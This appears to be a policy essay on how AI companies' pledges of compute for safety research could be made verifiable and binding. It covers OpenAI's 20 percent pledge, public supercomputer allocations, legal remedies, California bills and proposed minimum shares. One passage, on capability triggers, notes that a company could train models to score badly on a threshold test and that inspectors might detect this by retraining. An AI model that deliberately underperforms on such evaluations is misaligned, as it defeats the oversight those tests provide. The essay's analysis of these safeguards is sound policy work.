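A company can make a general promise more precise on its own. Anthropic's Transparency Hub links each of the company's practices to the voluntary agreements that call for it. Under public reporting, for example, it lists risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, shows to its board and opens to outside review. If seven months pass without a report, anyone can notice. A company could easily add a compute figure to such a report, and the figure would then be due on the same schedule.

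The White House Accord of September 2026, which six companies signed, apparently sets no amount of compute for safety research. In August, the White House declined to publish its framework for vetting powerful models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. There may be security reasons for keeping some tests secret, since a company could train a model to pass them. But if the whole framework is secret, the public can't tell whether a company has met it, however precise its wording.

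### Comparing the terms

| Commitment | Amount | Base | Period | Recipient | Reporting | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, perhaps one team | None promised | None |
| Call by Bengio and co-authors, 2023–24 | At least one third | AI research budgets | None | Safety and ethical use | None | None, as it was a demand |
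| White House commitments, 2023 | No compute amount | None | Until regulation replaces them | None for compute | None for compute | None |
| Company gifts to the US pilot, 2024 | Separate sums, some of them "up to" | Fixed sums | The pilot | Researchers and teachers who win awards | Public list of projects | None known |
| Nvidia's UK pledge, 2026 | $250 million of computing | Fixed sum | Five years | British researchers, split not published | None reported | None reported |
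| INCITE | Up to 60% | Available time on named machines | Every year | Projects chosen by reviewers | Awards, and yearly reports on use | Projects can lose unused time |
| EuroHPC | 35% or 50% on many machines | Time on each machine | Life of the machine | Projects chosen through open calls | List of chosen projects | The EU has paid for its share |

Outsiders can trace the compute furthest in the last two rows. In both cases, the base is a machine that anyone can look up, each recipient gets a definite award, and the people who allocate the time have no product of their own competing for it. The US pilot also makes definite awards, so outsiders can trace its projects, but they can't trace the full value of the companies' gifts.

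Seven cases are too few to show that these features caused the delivery, and the features nearly always occur together, so the table can't separate the effect of a public list from the effect of a fixed machine. The public programmes also exist to give computing time away, so a laboratory director who delivers 60 percent of Frontier to outside scientists is doing the job the government pays for. A manager at OpenAI who gives 20 percent of the chips to a safety team is delaying the next model. OpenAI might have fallen short even with a public list of awards, but the shortfall would have been much harder to deny.

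Giving $50 million a year is also easy for Nvidia, which sells chips by the million and is the most valuable company in the world. Even perfect delivery in Britain would therefore be weak evidence that an AI company would keep a much more expensive promise to deliver a fifth of its compute.

The public programmes also avoid the problem of growing capacity, which did most to shrink OpenAI's pledge. Frontier has roughly the same number of GPUs each year, so 60 percent of it provides roughly the same amount of compute. An AI company could copy this by assigning a particular cluster to safety research, which outsiders could check almost as easily as they can check a public machine. But the cluster's share of capacity would shrink as the company grew, and its chips would age. The company would have to keep adding new machines to the cluster, and someone would have to check that it did.

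## Ways to make a compute share binding

A company can take back chips it has assigned to safety research, so how binding a compute pledge is depends on who could stop the company from doing so. Staff can protest, directors can overrule managers, and a contract partner, shareholder or regulator may be able to sue. Anyone who sues has to prove what the company promised, which is hard if it never defined the total compute the share is measured against, the schedule or the eligible work.

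### Staff and public pressure

Employees can press a company to keep its pledge without a legal case. They can object or leave, and AI companies compete hard for them. OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, when they rebelled over Altman's firing and he returned within days. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that in 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

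In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a subtler pressure that comes from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. A high safety share could spread the same way, but only if candidates can compare companies' shares.

Protest did not get the Superalignment team its compute, and OpenAI did not publish usage figures in response to Leike's public resignation or the senators' letter. Vague wording weakens such pressure because staff can't be sure the company broke its word. *AI companies' commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that companies distinguish their plans from their binding commitments. If OpenAI had called the 20 percent a plan, researchers would have known not to rely on it.

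### Boards

Directors can demand usage figures and order managers to make up a shortfall without proving that anyone broke the law, but they need someone to bring them the figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

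Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at the company work on safety. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that, in Kolter's experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. The headcount doesn't show whether those people had GPUs, which a board could check if it received compute figures every quarter.

Directors also need enough power to prevail when they disagree with management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders, chooses some of the company's directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could push for more safety compute but could not force it if both groups objected.

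Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. They would have to prove more than a missed target, because Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Members of the public can't bring this kind of suit.

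### Contracts with a named recipient

A public pledge is usually not a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. An internal safety team can't enforce the pledge, because it is legally part of the company. A researcher who took or kept a job because of the pledge has a slightly better argument. Courts sometimes enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result, and Leike called OpenAI's pledge an effective retention tool. But the researcher would need to show that the promise was clear, and OpenAI could answer that it had expected many teams to contribute.

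A company can avoid these problems by signing a contract to give an outside recipient, such as a university or a safety nonprofit, a stated number of GPU-hours each quarter in return for research. To enforce the contract, the recipient would have to prove that it did the agreed work and that the company did not deliver the compute. To protect research inside the company, an independent trust could hold the right to part of the company's cloud capacity and lend it to the safety team. Phrases like "aims to provide" or "subject to availability" would remove most of the protection these arrangements offer.

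Money is a poor remedy when chips are scarce, so the contract should entitle the recipient to the missing GPU-hours. The model clause bans larger training runs after a shortfall, but Lifland warns that if a rule delays only training, researchers keep improving their methods, which can cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumes. A stronger penalty would also take GPU-hours from capabilities experiments.

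Anyone relying on an old promise must also sue in time. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused its leaders of betraying its founding purpose as a charity. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, KTVU reports. The time limit was two to three years. OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Musk's donations came without restrictions, but the dismissal for lateness doesn't settle whether the founding promises were binding. Musk plans to appeal.

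This timing problem can affect multi-year compute pledges. OpenAI's four-year pledge period runs until July 2027, so a claim that it failed to deliver may be premature before then. But the time limit for a claim that the announcement was deceptive could start once people had reason to suspect deception. If that was in May 2024, when Leike complained publicly, a three-year limit would expire two months before the pledge period ends.

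### Consumer-protection law

Regulators can act against deceptive statements even when there is no contract. The US Federal Trade Commission has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive them. State attorneys general have similar powers. Customers in California can also sue if they lost money because of the statement.

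The hardest part is probably showing that a compute pledge affected customers' choices, since few people can have subscribed to ChatGPT because of research on superintelligence. But a statement doesn't have to describe the product itself to be grounds for a suit. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike later settled.

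Missing a target doesn't prove deception either. The best evidence would show that the company had no plan to keep its promise when it made it. In OpenAI's case, that could be budget documents from July 2023, or testimony confirming that Murati called the commitment unrealistic. OpenAI could reply that the 20 percent was an honest ambition and that circumstances changed. This defence is weaker for a percentage with a stated base and period than for phrases like "safety is our priority", which courts usually consider too vague to mislead anyone.

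Statements about the present are easier to test than promises. Kwon's 2024 statement that OpenAI continued to uphold its commitment was either true or false when he wrote it. But without a schedule or a definition of safety work, OpenAI could defend almost any amount of compute as consistent with the commitment.

### Securities law

Once a company sells shares to the public, investors have legal claims that customers lack. If the offering document contains a false statement that matters to investors, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without proving that the company lied on purpose. For later statements, such as a blog post about safety compute, investors generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss.

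The need to prove a loss makes investor lawsuits a poor tool for enforcing a safety pledge. A company that promises 10 percent of its compute to safety and delivers 2 percent has more chips for customers and new models, so news of the shortfall might raise its share price. The price would be more likely to fall if customers left or regulators stepped in. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't have to prove that investors lost money, but it must show that the statement mattered to them.

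Whether a statement can be challenged in court also depends on its wording. A court could hardly test Anthropic's stated purpose of "responsible development", but the company's estimate that safety took 6 percent of research compute is specific enough to be wrong. Investors could challenge such an estimate if the company didn't believe it or misled them by leaving out facts.

Companies that fear these suits have a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic, in its share-offering document, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it doesn't intend to pace AI development on its own. Such cautious wording avoids giving investors false hopes, but it also leaves them without a safety promise to enforce.

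### SB 53 and the bills that would go further

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law doesn't set a minimum share of compute for safety, but a company could include one in its framework. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies start by putting their compute disclosures there.

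The state attorney general would then have to prove that the company missed the minimum in its framework or made a materially false statement about complying, but not that any customer or investor lost anything. SB 53 also protects some employees who report violations, which matters because outsiders rarely see records of refused GPU requests.

The fine is at most $1 million per violation. At Anthropic's spending rate in the second quarter of 2026, one percent of its compute cost about $56 million a quarter. If a quarter's shortfall counted as one violation, the fine would be less than 2 percent of what the company saved by falling one percentage point short.

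A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, or it can word the framework loosely from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. An attorney general would have little to enforce if a company had promised only to "work towards" 10 percent. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to start making the disclosures as soon as possible through a channel with real liability, such as financial reports or a dedicated regulation.

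Two California bills could change this. Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) expects AB 1 to bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27, which would cap research compute, would go much further. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented it on 7 December (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). From July 2027, the bill would let the Office of Emergency Services, a state agency, set a minimum amount of compute for safety (Lifland and colleagues). Companies would report every month how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*).

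SB 27's fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Five percent of Anthropic's compute cost about $3 million a day in the second quarter, so a five-point shortfall would still be profitable after a fine of $1 million a day. A fine of 0.01 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at that quarter's rate, would be about $4.6 million a day, enough to make the shortfall unprofitable.

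Congress could block such a law. A draft federal act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

### Proposals for a minimum share

The AI Futures Project, the research group on whose blog Lifland and Larsen publish, proposes two legal minimums. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research.

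Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research they do with the 25 percent of compute and, with some approved exceptions, the code. A company that secretly used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and then share the benefit with its competitors. Inspectors could therefore mostly check whether the company had published the work, rather than decide whether each project counted as safety research.

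If companies fear that publication will leak their best methods, they may run safety experiments on outdated code, and the results may not apply to their newest models. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold details. It would also start with a minimum share of about 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25 percent once the rules worked.

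A company could get around the customer minimum by having an outside firm generate training data with its models and then buying the data back. As safeguards, the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer conversations.

Unlike a safety minimum, a cap on capabilities research does not by itself guarantee safety researchers any compute, because a company could give all the freed chips to customers. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

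### A share that rises with capability

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic idea behind a capability trigger. A company or regulator names a "tripwire capability" in advance, and if a model reaches it, the company must take additional measures. The trigger needs a test, a threshold, a rule for when to run the test, and a duty that starts if the model crosses the threshold.

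ptd proposes 25 percent for safety by 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This figure is the midpoint of 20 to 30 percent, which ptd gives as the lower end of the share of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety.

The threshold comes from comparing the most damaging AI attack so far with Chernobyl. The attack, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, cost $3 billion to $6 billion, and the strongest public model at the time scored 169. Chernobyl cost about $700 billion, which is 117 to 233 times as much, or about seven to eight doublings. If danger doubles every five points, a disaster as costly as Chernobyl becomes possible at a score between 203 and 208.

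ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified, and the result depends on it almost entirely. If danger doubled every ten points instead, the same method would give a threshold of about 240. The damage from a hack also depends on the victim's security, not only on the attacker's model. The proposal is more useful as a precedent than as a measurement, which is largely how ptd defends it. ptd even admits that 25 percent looks like "a bad joke" so close to 210, the score at which one forecast expects AI to surpass top human experts at nearly everything.

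A capability trigger can fail if a company trains its models to score badly on the test, although the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could detect this by retraining the model on the tested skills and seeing whether its score jumps. It can also fail if the test doesn't measure the danger. Capability scores call for the same caution as thresholds of training compute, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends treating as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny because they don't measure risk precisely.

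If a single threshold raised safety's share of a company's compute from 5 percent at 204 points to 25 percent at 205, the company would have a strong incentive to keep its reported score at 204. A model might also jump from 195 to 210 in one training run, before the company had enough safety staff to use the extra chips. If the share instead rose steadily from 5 percent at 170 points to 25 percent at 205, each point would add about 0.6 percentage points. A small error in the score would then matter little, and safety teams would have time to grow.

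### What Gan's model adds

The compute that a minimum share moves to safety has to come from another use. Gan uses a model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. At the start, capabilities research gets 50 percent of compute, safety gets 5 percent and customers get 45 percent. The model covers an 18-month period, from when AI can fully automate coding to when it surpasses top experts.

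Capabilities research speeds up with the square root of its compute, so halving its share slows it to 71 percent of its former pace. This delays the end of the period by only about four months, because the slower company reaches the later stages when it has more chips. At any moment the danger is:

danger per month = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk of operating at the current level of capability for a month, k is the risk of each step forward, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Slower research means more months at each level, which adds risk but also gives S more time to grow.

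| | Taken from customers | Taken from capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| What customers lose | Service during the 18 months | Better models, and freed chips, which arrive later |
| What safety gains | More knowledge | The same knowledge, and more time to learn |
| Risk reduced per unit of lost service, if all freed chips can serve customers afterwards | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| The same, if none can | 0.084 | 0.111 |

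The better source of the compute therefore depends on what happens to the research chips after the period ends. If they can all serve customers, customers lose a lot from delay, so the compute should come from customers' share. If customers can use less than 63.5 percent of all compute afterwards, capabilities research should give up some too. The better source also changes if capabilities research takes more than about 64 percent of compute at the start. Gan suggests that research is above that level in Anthropic's accounts, but the accounts don't separate research from free and internal use.

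Early safety spending protects against more of the danger, because in the model, three quarters of it comes during the second half of capabilities progress. Spending early also deprives customers of less, since the same share of compute will provide more valuable service later, when the company has more chips and better AI models.

Safety work that also advances capabilities makes a rule harder to plan. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 percent safety minimum would speed up capabilities as much as another 5 percentage points of capabilities research. In Gan's equation for research speed, cutting capabilities research from 50 to 5 percent delays the end of the period by about 15 months, or about 10 months with the extra 5 points. Gan's regulator allows a delay of at most 12 months, so it could accept the rule only if safety work has this side effect. The side effect also changes how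 soon customers get better models, and therefore how much service they lose under the rule. A regulator that sets the shares before it knows the size of this effect could choose badly.

Gan's risk figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The starting 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would cut this chance to 40 percent. With these inputs, moving compute from customers to safety lowers the chance from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. In both cases, the danger added up over the whole period roughly halves in the model, largely because of how productive Gan assumed safety research to be.

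### The case against fixed shares

The most familiar objection to a 25 percent minimum for safety is that managers would relabel capabilities projects as safety research by finding safety benefits in them. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful work as capabilities research, while the AI Futures Project would make companies publish it. Publication seems the better answer for a safety minimum, because it also gives other researchers something to use. But a company could still publish experiments that use a lot of compute and help nobody.

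Those experiments would be wasteful, and so would reserving chips for a team too small to use them. Gan's model also has diminishing returns, with an increase in safety's share from 5 to nearly 15 percent speeding up learning by only about 36 percent. Starting with a low minimum limits the waste. The AI Futures Project would also let companies meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, so a company short of safety researchers could lend its chips to people with experiments ready.

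Companies also worry about falling behind rivals. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent, with all of the increase taken from capabilities research, delays the end of the 18 months by about 18 days. That may matter in a close race, but it is a weak reason to refuse a modest minimum. A law covering all large American companies would remove most of the disadvantage relative to domestic rivals.

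A 25 percent minimum combined with a tight limit on capabilities research is a harder case, because Chinese companies could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. It argues that much of China's progress depends on copying American models and methods, so slower American progress would slow China too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a more durable advantage than a lead of a few months. These arguments depend on export controls and on preventing the theft of models.

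The most fundamental objection to compute shares is that they set a target for inputs, while the aim is to reduce risk. The AI Futures Project agrees, and considers constant shares worse than a well-run system in which outside assessors limit each company's risk, for example to 1 percent a month. Most of the delay from constant limits on research comes early, while models are still fairly weak, but slowing down matters most near the end. They also don't reward a company for switching to a safer but less efficient way of building models.

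But risk assessments depend on judgement, and companies will press assessors to be lenient. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Compute shares are cruder but harder to manipulate, since they depend on whether a company ran the GPU-hours. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out a practical way to slow AI, policymakers will adopt a flawed method when they need one. A small minimum share for safety, with published results, is easier to try than a full system of risk limits. If the minimum produces little useful research, a regulator could leave it at 5 percent or drop it.
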